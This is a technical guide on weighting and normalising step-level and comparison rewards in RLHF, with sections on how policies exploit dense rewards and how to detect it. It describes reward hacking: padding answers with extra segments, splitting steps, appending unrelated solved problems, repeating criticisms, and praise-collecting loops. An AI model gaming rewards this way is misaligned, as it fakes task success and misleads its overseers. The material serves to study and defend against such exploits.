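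The spread of comparison scores depends on how consistent the annotators were. If one group picks the better of two answers 95% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices puts the answers ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 apart. If a more hurried group picks the better answer 65% of the time, a model fitted to their choices puts them 0.62 apart. The difference in quality is the same, but the first model's reward gap is nearly five times as large.

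A comparison score also has no natural zero. This matters for a robot whose reward model scores every step, but not when every answer gets exactly one score. If all the compared clips had the same length, adding 0.1 to every step's reward changes no comparison, but it gives an arm that takes 50 steps to shelve a cup 3 more points than one that takes 20.

The scale of a step score depends on the label format. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 doubles the spread and quadruples the variance. With ratings, the scale also depends on clip length. Metz and colleagues fit the sum of a clip's predicted step rewards to a rating from 1 to 10, so a rating of 10 comes to an average of 0.2 per step in a 50-step clip and would come to 2 per step in a 5-step clip.

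### Equal weights, unequal influence

A policy learns from differences in score between the answers it might give to the same question. A signal that scores them all the same has no effect on the update, so a signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary across those answers.

Suppose an answer has ten segments, and each independently scores +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each score has a variance of 1. With a weight of 0.3, each segment adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of the reward, and all ten add 0.9. One comparison score with the same variance and weight adds 0.09. The step signal therefore accounts for 0.9 / 0.99 = 91% of the variance.

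If the program averages the ten step scores instead of summing them, their variance falls by a factor of 100, to 0.009. The step signal then supplies only 9% of the total variance, although both weights are still 0.3. Dividing the sum by √10 would make the shares equal, but only if the step scores are independent. Real step scores are usually correlated, because a careless answer tends to have several faults. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sum before weighting is 10 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 28 instead of 10.

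| Step scores | Step share, independent | Step share, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 91% | 97% |
| Summed, then divided by √10 | 50% | 74% |
| Averaged | 9% | 22% |

The weights in a published formula are therefore a poor guide to each signal's influence. Fine-Grained RLHF, for example, gives relevance and completeness the same weight but scores relevance far more often.

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate the total regardless of their intended weights. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this with two automatic rewards, for agreement among a model's answers and for its confidence. When the rewards were added before being normalised, the confidence reward dominated the update to each token by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

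### Averaging, fixed scaling and clipping

The simplest remedy is to divide the step total S by the number of segments n:

R = w_s · S / n + w_c · C

Here C is the comparison score, and w_s and w_c are the weights. Because the step scores are averaged, long answers don't get more step reward just for being long, but each fault counts for less in a longer answer. With scores of ±1, one false sentence lowers the average by 0.67 in a three-sentence answer and by 0.1 in a twenty-sentence one.

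Standardising the signals before adding them avoids this, if the scale is fixed:

R = w_s · S / σ_S + w_c · C / σ_C

σ_S and σ_C are the typical spreads of the two signals, measured once on answers from the initial policy. Each spread should be measured among answers to the same question. When a Bradley–Terry model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, adding a constant to its scores for all the answers to one question doesn't change its loss, so a spread measured across questions may consist mostly of these arbitrary constants.

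Full standardisation also subtracts the mean. This makes no difference to a reward given once per answer, but when the mean is subtracted from every segment's reward, an extra segment of average quality adds nothing to the total. If 80% of segments are clean, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so a clean segment's reward goes from +1 to +0.5 and a faulty one's from −1 to −2.

Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit c with the limit, so one extreme score cannot dominate an update. But it also removes the differences between scores beyond c. With a limit of 2, improving an answer's score from 2.5 to 4 gives the policy no extra reward. Clipping each step score also lets the total grow with the number of steps, since ten scores between −1 and 1 can still add up to 10.

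Another way to bound the reward is to build the range into the formula. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) adds a step score between 0 and 1 to an outcome of 0 or 1, then subtracts 1. Steps in failed attempts then score between −1 and 0, and steps in successful ones between 0 and 1. For a comparison score C, which isn't a binary outcome, σ(C − C_ref) also gives a value between 0 and 1. This value is the predicted chance of beating a fixed reference answer to the same question, so 0.5 means as good as the reference.

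### Standardising advantages separately

GDPO standardises each signal within the group of answers sampled for one question:

A_k = (r_k − mean_k) / std_k

A = w_1 · A_1 + w_2 · A_2 + …

GDPO then standardises A over the whole training batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady however many rewards there are. Basic GRPO adds the rewards first and standardises only the sum. The table compares the two methods on four answers of ten segments each, with equal weights and without GDPO's batch step.

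| Answer | Step total | Comparison score | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | +0.55 | +0.39 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | −1.10 | +0.06 |
| C | 8 | −0.5 | +1.10 | −0.06 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | −0.55 | −0.39 |

The comparison model rates B highest and C lowest. Summing the two signals before standardising them nearly erases this ranking, because the step totals vary three times as much as the comparison scores, and training then discourages B the most. Standardising each signal separately gives them equal weight, so neither overrides the other where they disagree.

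*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on tool calling, in which a model picks a software tool and fills in its arguments. Programs scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Compared with summing first, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs with a small model. When Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods, GDPO gained 1.9 and 0.6 percentage points on database queries, and at most 0.3 on following instructions, which is less than the variation between runs.

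GDPO performed poorly in other experiments. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on mathematics with one automatic reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit.

| Method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion | Within length limit, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| Rewards summed first | 39.0% | 46.3% | 96.4% |
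| Advantages standardised separately | 38.8% | 45.4% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

Separate standardisation did about as well as summing, so the collapse probably comes from GDPO's batch step or from the implementation. If the rewards vary in only one group in ten, the batch step multiplies the few nonzero advantages by about three, which might destabilise training. However, Liu and colleagues found that removing the batch step occasionally made training fail, so the cause remains unclear.

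DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' method, multiplies each reward's advantage by that reward's spread and divides the result by the weighted sum of the spreads. The multiplication cancels the division by std_k, so the reward with the larger spread regains its larger influence. This does little harm when both rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they did here, but it would bring back the 91% share in the ten-segment example. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares DVAO with GDPO on tool calling, where the reward ranges differ. GDPO was more accurate with the smaller model (50.4% against 48.6%) and slightly less accurate with the larger one (53.7% against 54.2%).

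Zheng and colleagues also point out an imbalance that GDPO does not correct. A reward has no effect in a group where all the answers score the same, so its total influence over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If 95% of answers are free of errors, an error flag varies in only 19% of groups of four answers, while a comparison score varies in practically all of them. Their method, DARA, takes the reward that varies less often and multiplies its advantages by the square root of the ratio between the two shares, here √(1 / 0.19) = 2.3, up to a cap. The main version applies this multiplier only to positive advantages, to avoid penalizing answers more heavily when they are good in other respects.

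With automatic rewards for tool calling, DARA's format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 for GDPO, but final accuracy was similar. DARA carries an added risk with human step labels, because it amplifies false alarms when a step model flags few steps and many of those flags are wrong.

### When dividing by the spread backfires

Dividing rewards by each group's spread makes all groups look equally informative. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups of answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standardising turns both into −1, 0 and 1. In a diagnostic run, subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread led to faster improvement and a higher peak.

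Comparison scores are especially prone to this problem because they are noisy. If four answers are almost equally good, most of the difference between their scores is error, and the division makes that error as large as a real difference in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division helped with dense, noisy scores and made little difference for mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that training was more stable without the division when rewards were tightly clustered.

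The division can also cancel a weight entirely. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, so that the attempts differ only in a step reward s with weight w. Then

A = w · (s − mean) / (w · std) = (s − mean) / std

and w has disappeared. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next, scored by fixed rules. Training collapsed at weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, with final success rates of 0% or 1%. Leaving out only the division restored success to the level reached without the extra reward. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the algebra doesn't depend on the experiment.

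Leaving out the division isn't always safe. In the tool-calling test by Liu and colleagues, models trained with GRPO followed the required format 76.3% of the time with the division and 0% without it. This is probably because the correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1, so groups whose responses differed only in format had little effect on training.

Fixed scaling should avoid both problems. If the typical spread across many questions is 0.3, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become advantages of −1.67, 0 and 1.67, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become −0.17, 0 and 0.17. The two signals share a common scale, near-ties produce only small advantages, and the weights keep their effect. None of these experiments tested fixed scaling directly.

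Some choices seem to matter less. *ExpRL* (2026) compared three ways of centring step scores from a language-model judge and got broadly similar results.

### Choosing which answers to standardise over

A large penalty for failure can hide the differences between successes. Suppose three circuit designs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a fourth is invalid and gets −5. If all four scores are standardised together, the valid designs have advantages of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.53, so the policy learns little beyond avoiding invalid designs. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to improve analog circuits, therefore standardises validity over all candidates and performance only over those with a measured result. The three valid designs then have performance advantages of −1, 0 and 1.

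*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule for mathematics. A program checked the final answer, and a language model graded the reasoning of the whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. People didn't supply the training rewards, but three human annotators graded 500 solutions in the same way, and their majority verdict matched the model's 91% of the time.

| Combination of the two rewards | Accuracy on OlympiadBench |
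|---|---|
| Final answer only | 46.3% |
| Rewards multiplied | 46.7% |
| Standardised separately, reasoning over all solutions | 49.6% |
| Standardised separately, reasoning over correct solutions only | 51.3% |

The last two rows differ because wrong solutions got 0 for reasoning. When standardised over all solutions, the reasoning score mostly separated right solutions from wrong ones, which the answer check had already done, so this was a form of double counting. A team using human feedback could limit it by standardising step scores only among answers with similar comparison scores. The weight on reasoning also mattered, as halving it lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

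### Constraints and gates

Some faults shouldn't be tradeable for a better style at any price. A team can then maximise the comparison score subject to a minimum average step score d. The usual way to do this uses a weight λ that changes during training:

R = C + λ · (S − d)

λ ← max(0, λ − η · (average S − d))

The constant η sets how fast λ changes. λ grows when the policy falls short of d and shrinks towards zero when the policy exceeds it. The team no longer has to choose how to weight the signals against each other, but it must choose d in the units of an imperfect step model. If the policy can't reach d, λ keeps growing until the comparison score has almost no influence.

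A gate is stricter and applies to each answer separately. It counts one reward only if another reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues used a gate because changing the weights had little effect. Their model could write short answers much more easily than correct ones, and cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers to competition problems exceeded the length limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

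With human feedback, a gate could award the comparison score only if the step model flags no sentence as false. But if the model wrongly flags 10% of true sentences, an answer with ten true sentences would pass only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

People's choices can also determine the weights. This takes a set of comparisons that neither reward model trained on, and the model

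P(A preferred to B) = σ( w_s · [S(A) − S(B)] + w_c · [C(A) − C(B)] )

This is a logistic regression with two unknowns. Unlike refitting C around fixed step scores, it leaves both reward models unchanged. If the two differences are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, 400 comparisons give each weight a standard error of about 0.1, or somewhat more when the choices are easy to predict.

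The regression also detects double counting. For the faultless, false and incomplete versions of the four-sentence answer, it returns w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, because the comparison scores already explain all of people's choices. As with refitting C, the judges should see the fact-checkers' marks, so that faults they would otherwise overlook still count. None of the experiments above learned weights this way.

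### Why the scales drift

Weights that are suitable at the start of training may not stay suitable. If a fraction q of segments is faulty, a score of ±1 has a variance of 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when half the segments are faulty and 0.19 when 5% are. In the ten-segment example, this drop in variance reduces the step signal's contribution from 0.9 to 0.17. The policy may also start writing answers unlike any that people compared, and the comparison scores may spread out. If their variance rises from 1 to 4, they contribute 0.36, and the step signal's share has fallen from 91% to 32% with the weights unchanged. Longer answers raise the step signal's share because they have more segments to sum.

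Right-or-wrong signals can fade during training. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Retraining a reward model mid-run can also change its scale suddenly. The scale can shrink severely, as Event2Reward's collapsed output range shows.

Standardising every group again at each update hides this drift. The advantages keep their usual size while the differences behind them shrink to noise.

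### What to log

Average rewards aren't enough. Wang suggests monitoring how much of the spread comes from the dense reward, but had logged only averages and so couldn't measure it afterwards. At each update, a pipeline should record:

- the variance of each signal among answers to the same question, before and after weighting
- the share of groups in which each signal varies at all
- the correlation between the two signals
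- each signal's share of the advantage, Cov(A_k, A) / Var(A), where A_k is its weighted advantage and A is the total before any batch rescaling

The shares add up to 1 and take the correlation into account. If the step signal has a variance of 0.9, the comparison signal has a variance of 0.09, and their correlation is 0.5, the step signal's share is 82%. With a correlation of −0.5, its share is 107% and the comparison signal's is −7%, so answers with higher comparison scores tend to receive lower advantages. A correlation close to 1 suggests that the signals measure the same thing, so adding them may count it twice.

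In PPO, calculating each signal's share requires a separate value prediction for that signal. The two sets of advantages then add up to the usual total because generalised advantage estimation only adds and scales rewards and predictions.

### A tuning procedure

1. Decide whether a fault should count equally in short and long answers. If so, sum the step scores. Otherwise, average them.
2. Sample about eight answers to each of several hundred questions from the initial policy. Measure each signal's typical spread among answers to the same question, and divide by these two fixed numbers. If the comparison model was fitted around the step scores, skip this step and the next, because changing either scale would undo the fit.
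3. Fit the two weights to held-out comparisons by well-informed judges. If the combination predicts their choices no better than one signal alone, there is no case for using both.
4. Set clipping limits that affect fewer than about 1% of scores, and add a gate only for faults that no other quality can excuse.
5. Run short trainings with the step weight halved, unchanged and doubled, and have people compare the resulting answers. The total reward can't settle this, because its meaning changes with the weight. If the weight makes no difference, one signal is probably much easier to satisfy, and a gate may work better.
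6. During the main run, set a band for each signal's share of the advantage, such as half to twice its starting value. If a share leaves the band, find out why before rescaling. A step signal that fades because the faults are gone needs no correction.
7. If a correction is needed, pause the run, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and repeat steps 2 and 3. Frequent small changes are worse than a few large ones when there is a value network, since it has to relearn its predictions each time.

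## How dense signals get exploited and how to detect it

Even when the two signals have suitable scales, a policy can raise its step scores without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. It can write more segments, repeat movements that get positive feedback, make its mistakes where no label covers them, or produce text that the step model scores too highly. The right remedy depends on which of these the policy is doing, and a remedy for one can encourage another.

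### More segments, more reward

Fine-Grained RLHF scores each sub-sentence +1 if the relevance model passes it and −1 if not, with a weight of 0.3. If an extra sub-sentence passes with probability p, it adds an average of

0.3 · p − 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 · (2p − 1)

to the reward. This is positive whenever p is above one half, so padding pays as soon as it passes more often than it fails. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the relevance model passed 51.3% of the sub-sentences from the policy with standard weights and 63.7% of those from the policy that wrote the shortest answers.

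| Chance of passing | Weight | Average reward for one more sub-sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.513 | 0.3 | 0.008 |
| 0.637 | 0.3 | 0.082 |
| 0.637 | 0.4, as in that run | 0.110 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.240 |

These figures are inferred from the reward formula, since Wu and colleagues didn't measure the incentive. They also use the average pass rate, but the policy's decision depends on how likely the next sub-sentence is to pass. If a policy finds filler that passes 90% of the time, ten pieces of it add 2.4 points on average. The policy may not need new content, because a sub-sentence ends at a comma or semicolon, and an extra comma can turn one clean sub-sentence into two.

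The factuality model creates a bigger incentive to add sentences. It passed 81.6% of sentences, and its reward has a weight of 0.5, so an average extra sentence earns 0.5 × (0.816 − 0.184) = 0.316 for factuality alone. A value network doesn't remove this incentive, because ending the answer gives up the reward the network predicts for continuing.

Yet the answers hardly grew in that experiment, from a mean of 97 tokens before training to 102 afterwards. The penalty for moving away from the initial model probably limited their length. The relevance model also limited it, since answers became much longer without it.

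Averaging the step scores changes the exploit without removing it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a step model for mathematics on automatic labels. A language model checked every solution 16 times, and each step was labelled with the majority verdict. One of the paper's rewards was 0.4 times the share of correct steps plus 0.6 times the verdict on the whole solution. With this reward, the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps.

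Suppose two of a solution's ten steps are wrong. Splitting the eight correct steps into eighteen raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 90%, which adds 0.04 to the reward because the share has a weight of 0.4. This reward did worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared, even though the gain from splitting steps seems too small to matter. The cause may be that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which cancels the 0.4 weight whenever all 16 solutions in the group get the same verdict.

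Another of their rewards divided each step's +1 or −1 by the number of steps. The policy then put the entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward if the step model accepted it.

Their best reward used step labels only as a filter. Each token kept the whole solution's advantage if its step's label agreed with that advantage, and otherwise got zero. A correct step in a failed solution therefore received no penalty. Accuracy averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, versus 41.1% with the verdict alone. But without a penalty on steps, this method also led to inflated solutions. The step model was inaccurate on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the filter stopped working.

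Using human labels doesn't prevent this exploitation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a language model to criticise answers, rewarding it for matching human-written criticisms. The first version rewarded recall, the share of human criticisms that the model covered, so the model wrote far too many. A later version used the F1 score, which also penalises unmatched criticisms. But late in training the model began repeating identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the program that measured similarity check for repetition first.

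There are three simple ways to remove the reward for padding:

- **Charge for each segment.** A charge of 0.3 · (2p − 1) makes an average extra sub-sentence worth nothing. It has to change as p changes, and a charge that is too high teaches the policy to leave things out.
- **Only penalise.** *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses fixed rules to penalise software agents for empty commands, for a third identical command in a row and for steps without an action. Passing these checks earns nothing, so extra steps can't collect reward from them.
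- **Share out a fixed total.** In the method by Chen and colleagues, sentences divide the comparison score among themselves, so adding one doesn't enlarge the total unless the comparison model prefers longer answers.

### Loops that collect praise

A robot can collect reward indefinitely by returning to a state where people praised it. Suppose the arm is holding the cup above the shelf. Putting it down earns praise worth 1 and ends the episode. Moving back costs 0.5, and moving above the shelf again earns 1. With a discount factor of γ, moving back and forth forever is worth

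(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of putting the cup down | Value of moving back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

The arm chooses the loop once γ exceeds about 0.82, even though the trainer punishes every backward movement. The praise in each round is larger than the punishment, so the net reward is positive.

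Knox and Stone called such loops positive circuits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and traced them to people's tendency to give more praise than punishment. They studied the loops in more detail in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), where people taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-square grid, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The robot had no other reward. It learned to predict the trainer's feedback and recalculated its plan about 40 times per move, so poor planning can't explain its failures.

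Performance was best at low discount factors and fell steeply as γ approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% created at least one positive circuit. At high discount factors, the robots that performed well had received the most negative feedback. This last result is a correlation, but it fits the explanation, since more negative feedback makes a loop less likely to yield a net positive reward.

Lowering γ prevents the loops, but the trainer then has to guide every movement. For this task, Knox and Stone found another remedy by moving the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and continuing learning without ending the episode. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off future reward, and the robot generally did well at every γ below 1.

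This worked less well when the robot updated its estimates mostly for squares near its current position, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do. Such a robot can settle into a nearby loop before it learns that the route through the goal is better. For a task with a natural end, rewarding changes in progress, as potential-based shaping does, is usually simpler.

Language-model agents can fall into the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that an agent paid separately for each step on a website will fill in fields forever and never submit the form. Paying for step rewards only after success stops this, but then a beginner that always fails gets no reward at all. The guide therefore recommends three treatments:

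- Rewards for safety and correct structure always apply.
- Rewards for progress depend on a check of the website's state, not on the text of the action. Filling in a completed field again changes nothing, so it earns nothing.
- Extras such as efficiency count only after success. This rule starts softly and becomes strict once the agent sometimes succeeds.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in a video-editing agent. The agent received an outcome reward and a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the video and reflecting. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

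The researchers reduced the failure by lowering the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On the first three task types, the agent scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. Phasing out the process reward avoided the damage but left little of its benefit in the final score.

### Faults that the step labels miss

Step labels also change which faults remain. Wu and colleagues report that over 80% of the factual errors people marked were in direct answers to the question, and that the factuality model caught over 80% of those. Suppose there are 100 errors, 80 in direct answers and 20 in background information. If the model catches 64 of the first group and 8 of the second, it misses 16 errors in direct answers and 12 in background information.

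If training removes every error that the model catches, the model gives the policy a perfect score even though 28 errors remain. The share of errors that are in background information rises from 20% to 43%. Training also doesn't penalize new errors of the kinds that the model misses, so their number can grow.

A step can also be correct but belong to the wrong question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired mathematical solutions with unrelated questions. The score from Skywork's step model usually fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score from Qwen's mostly stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues saw a policy exploit a similar weakness by adding an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer. The step model judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Strict format rules prevented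 this, including a requirement to give a single final answer with nothing after it.

To find such faults, annotators need to check segments that the step model did not flag. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen unflagged segments are faulty, then about 10% of all the policy's unflagged segments are faulty, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Repeating this check during training shows whether that share is growing. The annotators should look for every kind of fault in each segment, including factual errors in irrelevant text, which the workers in Fine-Grained RLHF skipped.

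### Steps that only look right

The step model may also overrate a segment that it does examine. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported an early case in mathematics. When the policy's reward included the sum of the step scores, the policy learned to repeat unnecessary reasoning steps because the step model still gave them high scores. The paper proposed two remedies that keep the total bounded. Clip limits the step scores. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so repeating a step gains nothing.

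*Stop Summation* (2025) introduces PURE, a method that values a solution by the lowest of its step scores instead of their sum. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a sum lets a few highly rated steps compensate for a wrong one. The table shows four solutions with invented scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
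| One faulty step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| The same, with three repeated steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| The fault corrected | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| One vague step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy gains more by repeating steps than by correcting a faulty one. If the reward is the minimum step score, extra steps can never raise it, but a vague solution scores highest because it contains little that the step model would score low.

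PURE matched the performance of training with automatically checked answers in 30% as many training steps, and did better when a few checked answers were added. But *Stop Summation* reports that training can still collapse when the step model wrongly rates solutions highly, and that current step models can't judge patterns such as endless repetition. Repetition doesn't lower the minimum step score if every repeated step gets a high score.

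*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's method with two step-level reward models, one conventionally supervised and one unsupervised, that were otherwise the same. With the supervised reward model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for a 7-billion-parameter model and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training was more stable with the unsupervised reward model, but for another 7-billion-parameter model, both reward models failed before training finished.

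Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a step model's score as the only reward. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the reward increase to style. With Skywork's step model, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen's, which scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, the policy wrote very little and avoided substance, like the vague solution in the table.

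This was a severe test because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve few AIME problems, so it could hardly increase its reward by solving them. A policy that can do the task will probably exploit the step model less. But most training sets include hard questions, and any policy will have the same difficulty on those.

A step model's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five families of step models with changes that don't affect a step's correctness, such as adding "clearly" or "by definition". The most accurate models were not reliably the most robust. Training on human labels doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Rahman and colleagues cite a step model trained on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels, that scored 56.5 on an error-finding test. Their own model, trained on automatic labels, scored 67.5.

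### When comparisons correct the step scores

A comparison score can counter an exploit if people notice the problem when they compare whole episodes, if the comparison model has learned to score it lower, and if the weighted score falls by more than the policy gains from the exploit. Padding often fails the last condition. Suppose people prefer the concise version of an answer 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. With a weight of 0.3, padding lowers the total reward by 0.25. If each extra sub-sentence adds 0.082, four of them more than make up for that loss, unless each addition lowers the comparison score further.

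Answers may get worse as padding increases, but the comparison data will contain few heavily padded answers if the initial policy rarely writes them. The comparison model therefore has to extrapolate when scoring them, while the step reward keeps growing with every added segment.

The comparison model may itself score longer answers higher. Chen and colleagues list length bias among the common problems of ordinary RLHF, which uses only a comparison score. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on preferences lowered the share of relevant sub-sentences from 51.3% to 48.2%, as measured by the relevance model. If both signals reward length, they will rise together while the answers get worse, so a correlation between them is no evidence that either is right.

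The length of the compared clip matters most for loops. Someone watching a full episode sees that the cup never reaches the shelf, but a two-second clip may show only the arm moving towards the shelf, which looks like success. Even a correct comparison may carry too little weight. In the example with γ = 0.99, the comparison score would have to add more than 23.6 points to make finishing worth more than the loop, so removing the loop's reward is the better solution.

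Comparisons are most useful against omissions and vague answers, and least useful against plausible false claims.

### A procedure for detecting exploitation

The average reward can't reveal these problems because it rises whether the policy improves or exploits the reward. A team needs tests before training, human judgements during training and a rule for when to stop.

**1. Developers can edit episodes before training.** They can make the changes below to about 100 ordinary episodes and record how the step total, the comparison score and the combined reward change. A person should confirm that each edit had the intended effect, since an added sentence may be useful.

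| Edit | Expected change in reward | If the reward does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Pad with irrelevant sentences or pointless movements | Falls | The policy can profit from extra segments |
| Repeat a good sentence or movement several times | Falls | Repetition or loops may pay |
| Cut the episode just before the answer or the placing of the cup | Falls sharply | Finishing is worth too little |
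| Split or merge steps without changing the content | Stays the same | The reward depends on how the policy divides its work |
| Swap the question for an unrelated one | Falls sharply | The reward ignores the question |
| Add phrases such as "clearly" | Stays the same | The reward favours a confident tone |

These edits reveal only exploits that someone has already thought of. Nie and colleagues note a similar limit in robotics, where repeating or reversing the frames of a successful demonstration can't produce failures absent from it. Rephrasing or extra wording barely changed the scores from the step models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, yet the policy still gained much of its reward from style.

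**2. Developers can train a policy to find the exploits.** They run a short training with only the step reward and a weak penalty for moving away from the initial model, then have people read or watch the highest-scoring episodes. This policy isn't meant for use, so its failures waste only computing time. The developers label its worst episodes, add them to the step model's training data and repeat the test.

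**3. Plotting the step return against fresh human comparisons.** During the main run, people should regularly compare episodes from the current policy with episodes from the best checkpoint so far, without knowing which is which. The plot should show the current policy's win rate next to its average step return. If the step return rises while the win rate falls below 50%, the policy is probably exploiting the step signal. If both fall, training is more likely to be unstable for some other reason.

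Checks for exploitation should start early and continue throughout training. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) also rewarded a model for longer reasoning, and found that exploitation usually appeared early in training and could cause a collapse from which the policy never recovered. In other runs, it appeared only late.

About 200 comparisons per check is reasonable. Annotators in the studies of long answers needed one to seven minutes per pair, so at that rate each check takes between 3 and 23 hours of human time. Between checks, programs can track the number of segments, the share of repeated text and the share of episodes that reach a final result. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to run the next check early.

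**4. Retrain with each signal removed.** If a fault appears, train two separate runs from a checkpoint saved before it began, one without the step signal and one without the comparison score.

| Without the step signal | Without the comparison score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears | Fault remains | The step signal |
| Fault remains | Fault disappears | The comparison score |
| Fault remains | Fault remains | Either signal is enough, or the cause is elsewhere in training |
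| Fault disappears | Fault disappears | The combination, for example its scales |

People should also judge the results of these runs, because each reward model will tend to give lower scores to the policy trained without it, whether or not the answers are worse.

**5. Setting the stopping rule in advance.** If two policies are equally good, the current one will win 86 or fewer of 200 comparisons with no ties about 3% of the time. Over ten checks, about a quarter of healthy runs would have at least one false alarm. A better rule is to pause at 86 wins or fewer, collect another 200 comparisons and stop only if the current policy again wins 86 or fewer. That lowers the chance of a false stop over ten checks to below 1%. If the current policy's true win rate is only 40%, the first batch triggers a pause in about five cases out of six.

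After stopping training, the team should return to the best checkpoint, since a collapsed policy may not recover. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* likewise reports some of its results from the last checkpoint before exploitation began. In mathematics, a program can find when exploitation began by checking answers. Tasks without checkable answers require human comparisons instead, so the team has to save checkpoints at least as often as it collects comparisons.

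From there, the team can label the episodes that the step model scored wrongly and retrain it. *Stop Summation* recommends repeating this as the policy changes. If the next run diverges again at about the same point, the policy has probably learned what it can from the step signal, and the signal's weight should fall to zero before that point.
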